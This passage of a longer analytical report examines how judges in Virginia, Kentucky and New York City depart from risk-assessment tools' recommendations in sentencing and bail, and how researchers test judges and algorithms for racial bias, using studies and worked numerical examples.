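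| Rule | Change in incarceration for all eligible defendants | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| What judges actually did | about +1 | about +4 |
| All low scorers avoid jail; judges decide the rest | −19.3 | +12.1 |
| Low scorers avoid jail, or get 12 months in jail instead of prison; judges decide the rest | −7.3 | +7.6 |
| As in the row above, but high scorers get the average sentence for their score and guidelines range | +4.7 | +11.4 |
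| All low scorers avoid jail; high scorers get that average sentence | −7.3 | +15.8 |

The last row is closest to the 2019 simulation. Its rule is severe for high scorers because any average sentence that includes jail time is above zero, so almost nobody in that group would avoid jail. Adding this requirement to the rule in the second row increases young defendants' disadvantage from 12.1 to 15.8 points. This increase of nearly 4 points roughly measures how much more the judges' lenient overrides helped young defendants than older ones.

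The rest of the gap between 4 and 15 points has more to do with older defendants. About 27% of eligible defendants were under 23, and combining the two columns using that share gives an estimate for each age group. Under the strictest rule, incarceration would have risen by about 4 points for the young and fallen by about 12 points for everyone else. Under the judges' actual decisions, it also rose by about 4 points for the young but barely changed for older defendants. These rough estimates suggest that full compliance would have widened the age gap mainly by keeping out of jail older low scorers whom the judges jailed.

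Stevenson and Doleac say that judges used their discretion to limit the tool's harm to young people, which is true for those with high scores. But judges also jailed many people of all ages whom the tool's recommendations would have kept out of jail. On these figures, the two kinds of override left young defendants about where full compliance would have put them.

### Whether leniency towards the young is principled

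The leniency that judges showed young high scorers is still the clearest evidence of mercy in any study of overrides. An override counts as merciful if the judge's reason for it is stable and relevant. The pattern was stable enough for researchers to detect it in thousands of cases, on both sides of the cutoff and among defendants who had the same judge. Random overrides would have helped older and younger defendants about equally. Youth is also a relevant reason, as lawmakers across the country have recognised, and Virginia judges could lawfully act on it.

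The pattern could also arise if judges knew that some young defendants were safer than their scores indicated. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building their own risk score from more detailed information. Among people with the same official score, those with a lower second score were no more likely to receive diversion. This is only a partial test, because the second score also came from court records and could not include anything a judge learned at the hearing.

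Judges might also have underestimated how often young people reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac think this unlikely because leniency towards the young has a long history, but they were inferring motives from sentences. Their view is supported by the fact that judges continued to favour the young after seeing who the tool rated high risk. However, judges could not see from the unticked box that age was the cause of the rating, so some may have discounted a warning without knowing what it was based on.

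On Tasioulas's strict definition, much of this leniency would count as equity. If a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft, he deserves less punishment, and a judge who gives him less is doing justice. The leniency is closer to mercy if the judge thinks he deserves the full sentence but spares him because prison would do more damage to someone his age. Stevenson and Doleac mention both motives, but their data cannot separate them. Both fit the broader definition of mercy as leniency for a reason the judge would apply equally to others.

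However, judges did not apply this reason uniformly. If about 14% of older high scorers received diversion, the table's figures imply that about 20% of comparable young ones did, while the other four in five still went to jail or prison. Youth made diversion more likely, but it does not explain which young defendants received it. Some of those decisions may have been just as principled, and others may have been random.

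Judges were also more lenient towards women. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have worried about separating mothers from their children, but the data don't show who had children. If this worry explains the leniency, fathers raising children alone should have received it too, but nobody has checked whether they did.

### Race

Judges were also more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high score. Black defendants without a diversion recommendation were 2.9 percentage points less likely to be spared jail. The gap grew to 4.5 points once Stevenson and Doleac controlled for age, sex, employment and their second risk score. In the published appendix, Black defendants' sentences were about 13% longer than those of other defendants with the same score and guidelines sentence before the same judge. That estimate controls for a version of the second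 risk score that uses race as a predictor, so a difference in risk is unlikely to explain the gap.

This looks like bias, though a comparison of court records cannot prove it. White defendants may have had better lawyers, or easier access to the treatment programmes that some judges want before ordering diversion. Even then, people with similar risk and similar records would have received unequal sentences.

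The tool was already less favourable to Black defendants. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same guidelines sentence. The largest causes of this gap were past incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac point out that being unemployed or unmarried does not make a person more to blame for a crime.

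Yet racial disparities across the state did not noticeably change when Virginia adopted the tool, probably because judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly. The estimates are so imprecise that Stevenson and Doleac could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' relative sentences. The gap in incarceration would not clearly have changed even if judges had always followed the tool. Four simulations in the appendix range from a relative fall of 2.3 points for Black defendants to a relative rise of 3.4 points, all within the margin of error.

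The 2019 version has a more worrying result for the judges who responded most to the tool. Stevenson and Doleac identified these judges by measuring each judge's jump in incarceration at the cutoff and selecting those with above-average jumps. After these judges began using the tool, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and their relative sentences grew by about 17%. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because the judges were more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than high-scoring Black defendants.

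Stevenson and Doleac call this result a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it. Their measure of responsiveness is noisy, because a judge can show a large jump at the cutoff by chance. The increase in incarceration is also not statistically significant by the usual standard, though the increase in sentence length is. Judges who take an interest in risk scores may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

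The same discretion therefore brought mercy to young defendants and unequal treatment to Black defendants. Among high scorers, defendants under 23 were 5.8 percentage points more likely to receive diversion and Black defendants were 4.5 points less likely, when the researchers estimated both effects together. A young Black defendant would on average have been only slightly more likely to receive diversion than an older white defendant with the same score. The researchers did not test whether judges made the same allowance for youth when defendants were Black as when they were white. If judges made less allowance for Black defendants, their leniency towards the young would also have been partly biased.

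### Mercy and error in bail simulations

Stevenson and Doleac argue that their findings weaken the case against bail judges. Simulations such as the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues rank defendants by risk and treat each departure from the ranking as a possible mistake. If bail judges dislike jailing teenagers as much as Virginia's sentencing judges seem to, some of those apparent mistakes are deliberate. The simulated gains would then be too high, because a court could achieve them only by jailing young people whom judges had chosen to spare.

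The obvious objection is that bail law does not allow judges to favor young defendants as less blameworthy, since before a conviction there is no blame to reduce. Stevenson and Doleac partly acknowledge this when they call the sole justification for pretrial jail "purportedly preventive".

This reply shows that a bail judge who releases a risky 19-year-old because of his age may have broken the rules, but not that she misjudged the risk. A city deciding whether to give its judges better forecasts needs to know whether she did, because forecasts can correct a mistaken prediction but won't stop a judge from releasing a 19-year-old she already knows is risky.

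The bail studies answer the question better because they tested for leniency by age. Rambachan and Ludwig still found systematic prediction mistakes after allowing for such leniency, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm even among defendants aged 25 or under. Stevenson and Doleac are probably right that simulations count some mercy as error, but leniency towards the young can account for only a small part of the errors researchers have found in bail decisions.

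## Race and departures from release recommendations in Kentucky and New York

Virginia's judges gave more of their lenient overrides to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score. Bail judges in Kentucky and New York City rarely have the chance to make a lenient override, because their tools recommend release for about nine in ten defendants. Nearly all their overrides are therefore harsh, and researchers have found that judges in both places reject release recommendations more often when the defendant is Black, though apparently for different reasons.

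### What Kentucky's law changed

Kentucky has used risk scores before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. The number of people incarcerated in the state grew sharply in the decade before House Bill 463, the June 2011 law that recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

The scoring stayed the same, but the law changed the phone call between the pretrial officer and the judge. Officers now had to report the risk level, which had been optional, and judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. A harsh override could easily mean jail, because Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds and a defendant without the money for bail could not pay a bondsman to post it.

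Megan Stevenson, who later co-wrote the Virginia study, published the first evaluation of the law in 2018. In the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points, The Intercept (2020) reported. The increase was larger among people with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Kentucky replaced its tool with the PSA in July 2013, so the change may also have contributed to the decline.

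Stevenson also found that the law's effects varied across the state. According to Albright, who built on this work, judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law. Kentucky's largest cities also have its largest Black populations, so this was partly a difference between rural and urban judges. Once Stevenson allowed each circuit court to follow its own trend, she found no remaining change in racial disparities.

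### Isolating the recommendation

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law. Albright wanted to know how much of that effect came from the recommendation alone. She used about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest.

A simple comparison suggests that the law had a large effect. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. That share rose by about 15 points afterwards, while the share for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, barely changed.

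Albright's main estimate comes from defendants near the high-risk line, between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to go free without money bail than those just above it. Part of that difference arose because judges also reacted to the word "high" and because defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both influences existed before the law, when the difference was 6.5 points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants scoring 14 who were going free without money bail.

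If officers had not always mentioned the risk level before the law, some of the 6.2 points could be judges' response to hearing it for the first time. Albright checked this by comparing defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, who got the same recommendation. Their release rates differed by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio implies that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Correcting for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives her estimate of 30 to 40%.

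She also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had a score of zero. A judge would have learned almost nothing new from hearing that such a person was low risk, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Judges had evidently been requiring money bail from some people who were plainly low risk, and they did so less often once the legislature advised against it. Private information can't easily explain this change, since a general law gave judges no information about individual defendants.

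Albright argues that recommendations shield judges from blame. She cites a news report that New York City judges, when releasing people under the state's bail reform, routinely said in court that the law had forced them to.

Adding the 15-point rise to the earlier 31% suggests that judges still overrode the law's recommendation for slightly more than half of the people it recommended releasing without money bail, either by requiring money or by ordering detention. Some of those overrides probably prevented missed hearings. In *No Money Bail, No Problems*, Albright (2025) studied a separate Kentucky programme that automatically released low-level arrestees without bail. The programme reduced the total time they spent in jail by 43% and raised the share who missed court by 3.3 percentage points, with no significant change in rearrests.

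### Kentucky's racial gap

A March 2024 version of Albright's paper also compared Black and white defendants. Before the law, judges released about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants without money bail. The law raised these rates by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same scores throughout the range that earned a recommendation, from 0 to 13. Among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

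The scores produced part of the statewide gap. Black defendants averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3, mainly because Black defendants were more likely to have missed court before or to have felony or violent convictions. If the recommendation alone had decided every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to go free without money bail. In practice they were 9.3 points less likely, so judges' choices account for about two-thirds of the gap.

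This could have happened even if no judge treated Black and white defendants differently. Suppose a rural judge sees 95 white and 5 Black defendants, and an urban judge sees 60 white and 40 Black defendants. All have low scores, and before the law takes effect, each judge releases 30% of them without money bail. Afterwards, the rural judge raises her rate to 50% for both groups, while the urban judge's rate stays at 30%. Across the two courts, 42% of white defendants are then released without money bail, compared with 32% of Black defendants.

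Most of the Kentucky gap seems to have come from differences in how judges and counties responded to the law. In over half the state's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. When Albright let the law's effect vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank from 8 points to 1.7. When she let it vary by county instead, the difference shrank to 2.4. She concludes that differences between judges explain about three-quarters of the racial difference.

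The remaining 1.7 points could be due to chance, but the margin of error is wide, running from a disadvantage of nearly 9 points for Black defendants to an advantage of about 5. Albright's data therefore neither show nor rule out that individual judges applied the recommendation less generously to Black defendants.

Among 114 judges with at least 50 decisions both before and after the law, Albright found that those whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher raised their release rates by about 4 points less. She suggests that the recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed counties. She connects this with research by Benjamin Feigenberg and Conrad Miller, who found that courts in the American South punish similar cases more severely in racially mixed areas.

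She had enough information on 94 of these judges to test other explanations. The pattern held when she accounted for the judges' race, sex and experience, whether they had faced an opponent at the last election, and how often the people they released had missed court or been arrested again. It lost statistical significance once she also accounted for the county's population and whether it was rural. Something else about city courts may therefore explain why judges there responded less.

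Differences in average severity between judges are level noise. When judges see similar mixes of defendants, level noise is unfair to individuals but not to any racial group. Kentucky's judges see different mixes, so it can disadvantage one group. If urban judges ignored the recommendation because of heavy caseloads, for example, the result was noise that happened to fall more heavily on Black defendants. It was bias if they ignored the recommendation because so many of their defendants were Black, even if each judge treated everyone in her own court alike.

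The April 2025 version of the paper leaves out the analysis of race, without retracting it or explaining why. It also lowers the main estimate of the recommendation's effect from 50% to between 30 and 40%, after the correction for judges who had not been hearing risk levels. Albright never applied that correction to the separate estimates for Black and white defendants, so those describe the effect of the law as a whole. The regional pattern is fairly well supported because Stevenson had found it independently, but the exact figures of 17.5 and 9.4 points come from a draft that Albright has since revised.

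### New York's release recommendations

New York City's tool recommends release more often than Kentucky's judges usually granted it. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examines how the city's judges responded to its recommendations in 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023. Before each arraignment, staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interviewed the defendant in a holding cell and scored the person's likelihood of returning to court. The judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer then received one of three recommendations: release on recognizance, consider all options, or do not release on recognizance.

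The tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of cases, and judges granted it in 63%. When the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges granted it in 83% of misdemeanor cases, 51% of non-violent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

The tool recommended release on recognizance at nearly the same rate for Black (87%), Hispanic (88%) and white (85%) defendants. Judges' decisions did differ by race, most of all in violent felony cases, nearly all of which remain eligible for bail under New York's 2020 reform.

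| Violent felony cases | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release on recognizance | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| *Where the tool recommended it:* | | | |
| Judge released on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge ordered supervised release (the remainder) | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| Judge set bail or ordered detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Judges ordered supervised release at nearly the same rate for each group, so the racial difference lies almost entirely in how often they released defendants on a promise to return to court rather than imposing bail or jail. Black defendants with a release recommendation were far more likely to face bail or jail than to be released on a promise, while the reverse was true for white defendants.

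Geography explained much of the racial gap in Kentucky, but it cannot explain much of the gap in New York City. In violent felony cases, judges followed release recommendations at similar rates in all five boroughs, from 27% in the Bronx and Manhattan to 33% in Brooklyn and Staten Island. Even if every Black defendant had appeared in the strictest borough and every white defendant in the most lenient, the gap would be 6 points rather than 17. Differences between judges in the same courthouse probably explain little as well, if strict and lenient judges still see similar defendants, as they did in the years Kleinberg and colleagues studied. Most of the gap must then come from judges treating defendants in the same courts differently because of their race or something correlated with it.

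For other charges, the chance of release did depend on the borough. A defendant with a non-violent felony charge and a release recommendation had a 72% chance of release on recognizance in the Bronx and about a 40% chance in Manhattan, Queens or Staten Island. In Queens, the rate for these cases had fallen from 50% to 40% in two years.

### What the controls establish

Goh and colleagues examined what else might explain the racial gap, using a statistical model of the 34,726 violent felony cases in which the tool recommended release on recognizance. They controlled for defendants' age, sex, borough, year, type and class of charge, criminal history, housing and access to a phone. These controls reduced the gap in release on recognizance from 17 percentage points to 9, and the gap in bail or detention from 15 points to 6.

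Roughly half of the original gap is therefore associated with facts other than race. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation if the defendant had recent warrants, a conviction in the past year or a pending case. They were about half as likely to follow it for people with no current address as for people who had spent at least three years at their last two addresses. Goh and colleagues point out that the tool already takes criminal history and housing into account. A person with an old warrant who is recommended for release has scored well enough despite losing points for the warrant, so a judge who then sets bail because of it is counting it twice.

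A judge who counts a fact the tool has already counted can create a racial gap even if she ignores race. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and 20 of the white defendants and 40 of the Black defendants have an old warrant. The judge releases half of those without a warrant and a tenth of those with one, whatever their race. She therefore releases 42 white defendants and 34 Black defendants. Controlling for warrants would eliminate this 8-point gap, because she treats defendants with the same record alike.

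Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give these facts too much weight, which is probably right. A release recommendation covers a range of scores, and people at the bottom of the range are riskier than people at the top, so a judge who is more careful with someone who has an old warrant may be responding to a real, though small, difference. In the agency's own validation study, 96% of released defendants with the top score of 25 attended every court date, as did 93% of those with 23 or 24. In violent felony cases, judges released 39% of defendants who scored 25 on recognizance and 29% of those who scored 23 or 24. The attendance figures cover all charges and only people whom judges released, but a drop of 3 percentage points in attendance would hardly justify a drop of 10 in release.

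The remaining 9 points are not a measure of racial bias. The researchers' charge categories were broad, and one combined robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping. Their record of past offences included only what the tool uses, such as felony convictions from the past ten years, while a judge may see a longer history. They also had no data on what prosecutors asked for, which older research suggests strongly influences judges. If Black defendants more often faced the more serious charges within a category, or prosecutors who asked for bail, that would explain some of the 9 points.

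The controls also do not show that the other 8 points were fair. That depends on which facts should matter. Bail decisions in New York are meant to depend on whether defendants will return to court, so two people who are equally likely to return are similar for that purpose. If the recommendation measures that likelihood well, the full 17 points represent worse treatment of Black defendants than of similar white defendants, whatever the judges' reasons. If a judge may properly give extra weight to an old warrant or a lack of housing, the 9-point figure is the better starting point. Goh and colleagues take roughly the first view of the disparity's effect, but they say the disparity does not necessarily show overt racial bias, because judges may sincerely believe that these facts predict missed hearings.

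The study also cites research that found no statistical association between race and court attendance in New York City. A judge who treated race itself as a sign of flight risk would therefore be mistaken. Finding out whether judges do this requires comparing how Black and white defendants behave after release, which the study did not attempt.

### Whether these were deliberate overrides

Goh and colleagues write of judges' "alignment" with the tool because they could not tell whether judges had looked at it. A judge who overrides the recommendation may have read and rejected it, or she may have decided as she always has without reading it. Only the first judge is disagreeing with the tool. The second is really giving a warrant too much weight rather than counting it twice. Training judges in what the score already includes might help the first judge but would do little for the second unless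 it also persuaded her to read the recommendation.

New York law also gives judges some reason to depart from the tool. The statute lists factors that judges must consider, and the tool leaves some of them out. Amendments in 2022 applied three of the listed factors to all cases: past violations of an order of protection, a history of using or possessing firearms, and whether the defendant allegedly caused serious harm. A judge who sets bail for someone with a history of gun possession may believe she is following the statute. Judges were strictest about weapons, following 11% of release recommendations in cases of violent felony firearm or weapon charges, compared with 48% in assault cases.

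Goh and colleagues reply that a listed factor should count only if it helps predict whether someone will return to court. By that test, it is hard to justify treating people accused of violence more severely, because in New York they are more likely to return than people facing other charges, even after controlling for other differences. The judges may instead have been worried about public safety, which New York law does not allow them to consider when setting bail.

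### Mercy when the tool already recommends release

A judge who departs from a recommendation of release on recognizance can only be harsher, because there is no milder option. The main results from both places therefore show how judges distribute extra severity, but give little evidence of how they distribute mercy when a tool advises severity. A judge might be too quick to set bail for Black defendants whom the tool rates low-risk and still be even-handed in the few cases where she spares someone it rates high-risk, or the reverse could be true.

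A judge can still show mercy in these cases by being less severe than usual. If she sets bail in most violent felony cases but releases a defendant who would otherwise lose her home, she has followed the tool and been lenient by her own standards. Women in New York's violent felony cases were 17 percentage points more likely than men to have a release recommendation followed, after the same controls. That is nearly twice the remaining difference between Black and white defendants. Judges may have been considering the defendants' children, as Stevenson and Doleac suggested about judges in Virginia, but again the data do not show which defendants had children.

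New York judges do make some lenient overrides. The tool advised against release on recognizance in 9% of cases, and judges granted it anyway in 4% of those involving violent felonies, 11% of those involving non-violent felonies and 25% of those involving misdemeanors. Bronx judges granted it to half of the misdemeanor defendants and a third of the non-violent felony defendants for whom the tool advised against it. They were also unusually willing to follow recommendations to release people on these charges, which suggests that they are more lenient in general rather than merciful towards particular defendants.

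Goh and colleagues report these lenient overrides by borough and charge but not by race. In Kentucky, judges released some high-risk defendants without money bail, and Albright found no consistent racial gap among them. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so these releases were not overrides.

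## Whether racial disparity comes from the judge or the algorithm

Comparing judges' decisions with a tool's recommendations is a fair test of the judges only if the recommendations are fair. Suppose a tool overstates the risk of Black defendants because police arrest them more readily. A judge who noticed this might override the tool leniently more often for Black defendants than white ones, and her overrides would look biased against white defendants even though she was correcting a bias in the scores. A judge who followed every recommendation would show no racial gap in overrides but would still pass on all of the tool's bias. Researchers therefore need a benchmark other than the score, and they have mostly used what defendants do after release.

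### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test for discrimination in 1957. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the idea with lending. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally well-qualified minority applicants.

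If a bail judge applies the same risk limit to everyone, the riskiest people she releases, known as marginal defendants, should commit misconduct at the same rate whatever their race. If marginal white defendants commit misconduct more often than marginal Black defendants, she is accepting more risk from white defendants.

Average misconduct rates can give the wrong answer. In this invented example, a judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants.

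| Risk of misconduct | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 30 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |

An even-handed judge releases everyone with a risk of 30% or less. About 14% of the white defendants she releases commit misconduct, compared with 22.5% of the Black defendants, so she seems to favour Black defendants even though she applies the same threshold to both groups. A biased judge also releases the ten white defendants with a 50% risk. About 18% of the white defendants she releases commit misconduct, which is still below 22.5%, so she too seems to favour Black defendants. Her bias shows only in the marginal rates, which are the risks of the riskiest defendants she releases from each group: 50% for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants.

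Researchers can estimate the behaviour of marginal defendants by comparing strict and lenient judges who hear similar cases, even though court records don't identify those defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 white defendants and police rearrest 10 of them, while a lenient judge releases 80 of a similar 100 and police rearrest 13. The ten additional people released account for three additional rearrests, a marginal rearrest rate of 30%.

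### Miami and Philadelphia

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) applied this method to 162,836 cases in Philadelphia and 93,417 in Miami. Philadelphia had seven full-time bail judges. In Miami, 170 trial judges took turns at weekend bail hearings, usually once or twice a year.

On average, released Black defendants were 1.9 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than released white defendants. Among marginal defendants, however, the estimated rearrest rate was 23.6% for white defendants and 1.4% for Black defendants, a gap of 22.2 points. A second method, which gave each judge equal weight, produced a gap of 23.1 points. Both estimates have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so the evidence that some bias exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

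The test cannot show whether the cause is prejudice or inaccurate belief. A judge who cares less about a Black defendant's freedom and a judge who overestimates his risk will make the same decisions. Arnold and colleagues tentatively concluded from other evidence that most of the bias came from stereotypes. Black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as white defendants to be in the riskiest 5%, and a judge might exaggerate that difference. The researchers calculated that judges would have released Black defendants at the observed rate if they believed these defendants' average risk was 28.8% instead of 23.5%. Black and white judges showed similar bias, which the researchers thought prejudice would not easily explain. The gap was also about 49 points among inexperienced Miami judges, with no statistically significant gap among experienced ones.

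These clues are fairly weak. The estimates for Black and white judges have wide margins of error, and the difference between experienced and inexperienced judges could be due to chance. Later evidence from New York also suggests the opposite about experience.

### Equally safe defendants in New York

A judge can pass the outcome test and still treat equally safe people differently. She might use race to predict risk, and do so accurately on average, which economists call statistical discrimination. Bail judges may not lawfully do this even when the prediction is accurate. Or she might ignore race but rely on criminal records that reflect unequal policing.

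*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) measured the combined effect of all these causes by comparing release rates for Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers know 30 of 100 white defendants and 40 of 100 Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. A judge releases 78 of the white defendants, made up of 15 of the 30 who would commit misconduct (50%) and 63 of the 70 who would not (90%). She releases 68 of the Black defendants, made up of 20 of the 40 who would commit misconduct (also 50%) and 48 of the 60 who would not (80%). The raw gap in release rates is 10 points. There is no gap among defendants who would commit misconduct, and a 10-point gap among those who would not, who are 65% of all defendants. The average gap between white and Black defendants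 who would behave alike is therefore 65% of 10 points, or 6.5 points. The other 3.5 points of the raw gap reflect the difference in risk between the two groups.

The researchers studied 595,186 New York City cases before 268 judges, from the same 2008–2013 records that Kleinberg and colleagues used. They estimated how many defendants in each group would commit misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a rearrest, if everyone were released. To do this, they extended the trend among lenient judges to a 100% release rate, as Angelova and colleagues later did in the mid-Atlantic city. The estimated misconduct rates were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

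Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in the same courts at the same times. A gap of 4.2 points (62% of the total) remained between white and Black defendants who would have behaved alike if released. Other ways of extrapolating from the data raised this estimate to 5.4 points. The remaining gap would disappear only if Black defendants' average risk were 51.6%, well above any of the estimates.

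About 87% of judges treated Black defendants worse than equally safe white defendants. A judge's racial gap in the first half of her cases helped predict her gap in the second half, so the differences between judges were not due to chance alone.

To separate the causes, Arnold and colleagues had to assume more about how judges decide. In their model, 65.1% of marginal white defendants and 57.6% of marginal Black defendants would commit misconduct, which suggests bias from prejudice or mistaken beliefs. This gap is much smaller than in Miami and Philadelphia, and only borderline statistically significant. Statistical discrimination also contributed, because Black defendants' average risk was higher. But judges had less precise information about individual Black defendants, which partly helped those defendants because unsure judges rely more on the group average, and that average was low enough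 for release.

Newly appointed judges showed less racial bias than their colleagues in New York but more in Miami. Inexperience may make judges rely on stereotypes, but evidently not everywhere.

New York's judges saw recommendations from the city's old checklist, and their final decisions include some that followed its advice and some that rejected it. The 4.2 points therefore cannot be attributed to overrides alone.

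### What a failed outcome test proves

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argued that the test used in Miami and Philadelphia can find bias where there is none and miss it where it exists. Mercy toward some defendants can cause a false finding of bias. Suppose a judge accepts a 40% risk from anyone who cares for small children and a 20% risk from anyone else. If the white defendants near her cut-offs are mostly carers and the Black defendants near them mostly are not, the white defendants in this group will commit misconduct about twice as often as the Black defendants. She will fail the test even though she applies the same cut-offs to both races.

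The test can also show bias against the wrong group. Suppose another judge accepts a risk of up to 40% from white carers but only 30% from Black carers. For defendants who are not carers, she accepts up to 20% if they are white but only 10% if they are Black. If her marginal white defendants are not carers and her marginal Black defendants are, the rates will be 20% for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants. She will appear biased against white defendants, even though she is harder on Black defendants in both categories.

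To rule out such cases, a researcher has to assume that race is the only characteristic of a defendant that affects the judge's standard. Canay and colleagues list speech, body weight and demeanour among the characteristics that must not affect it. This assumption is hard to believe, because Ludwig and Mullainathan found that judges are harsher to defendants who look dishevelled.

The assumption also implies that marginal defendants should get riskier as judges release more people, and the Miami and Philadelphia estimates do not seem to fit this. Marginal Black defendants there were safer than the average released Black defendant. Arnold and colleagues inferred that judges are badly wrong about Black defendants' risk. That is plausible, but it means the judges were not simply releasing people in order of risk.

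Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) replied in *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)* that they and their critics define bias differently. They imagine two zip codes whose residents are equally risky. Almost all the defendants from the first are Black, and almost all from the second are white. A judge hostile to Black people sets a stricter standard for everyone from the first zip code. Under the critics' definition she is unbiased, because she treats Black and white neighbours alike. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang consider that plainly wrong, and point out that the law forbids a neutral-looking rule adopted out of racial hostility. They define bias as a difference in the standards applied to marginal defendants, whatever produces it. In a separate correction, they conceded that their original formal definition was not precise enough.

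Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, argues only that a judge who fails a marginal outcome test cannot have been ranking defendants by an accurate prediction of misconduct and applying the same cut-off to all of them. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarising his work, notes that the reason may be mistaken beliefs rather than prejudice.

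Hull's reading seems the safest. If the law allows only risk to count at bail, a judge who accepts more risk from one racial group is favouring that group without a lawful reason. The test is useful for detecting this, but it cannot show whether she acted out of hostility, error or compassion for carers. The New York measure doesn't depend on a theory of judges' motives, so it would also count such compassion as disparity if carers were more common among white defendants.

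### Bias in the scores

Researchers can also test whether an algorithm recommends release equally often for Black and white defendants who would behave alike. The selective labels problem arises here too, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed, and no one observes how those people would have behaved. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) showed that researchers can run this test by estimating, for each racial group, the share of defendants who would behave well if released and how closely the algorithm's recommendations track that behaviour. Quasi-random assignment of judges makes both estimates possible.

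An algorithm can fail this test without using race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants, so a tool that adds points for youth raises Black defendants' scores more often. Tools also count past arrests, charges or convictions, which depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop.

Unequal policing can distort both a tool's risk scores and the rearrest records used to check them. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants commit a new crime, but police catch half of the Black offenders and a quarter of the white ones. The recorded rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A tool trained on those records will rate Black defendants as twice as risky, and it will look accurate when checked against rearrests.

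The same distortion makes judges look less biased than they are, because it exaggerates the misconduct of the Black defendants they release. Arnold and colleagues therefore say that their New York estimate may be too low. The estimate was similar when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on police.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that prediction models can add to the bias in their data. They analysed COMPAS records published by the news organisation ProPublica and found that common statistical models widened the racial gap already in them. They treat the gap as an effect of race itself, which requires the records to capture every other relevant difference between the groups, and court records may not.

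Their point about accuracy is more persuasive. Critics who say fairness adjustments make predictions less accurate usually measure accuracy against rearrests. If police arrest one group too readily, a fairer model may predict rearrests less accurately but actual offending more accurately.

### Two fairness measures that conflict

ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Critics replied that the comparison ignored differences in how often each group reoffended. The dispute involves two measures of fairness. A tool is equally calibrated if a given score means the same chance of reoffending in each group. It has equal error rates if people who will not reoffend are equally likely to get a high score whatever their group, and people who will reoffend are equally likely to get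 a low one.

An imperfect tool cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates. In this invented case, defendants rated high risk have a 60% chance of reoffending and those rated low risk have a 20% chance, whichever group they belong to.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
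| Rated low risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Rated high among those who do not reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Rated low among those who reoffend | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The ratings are equally calibrated for both groups, yet a harmless member of group A is about four times as likely as a harmless member of group B to be rated high risk.

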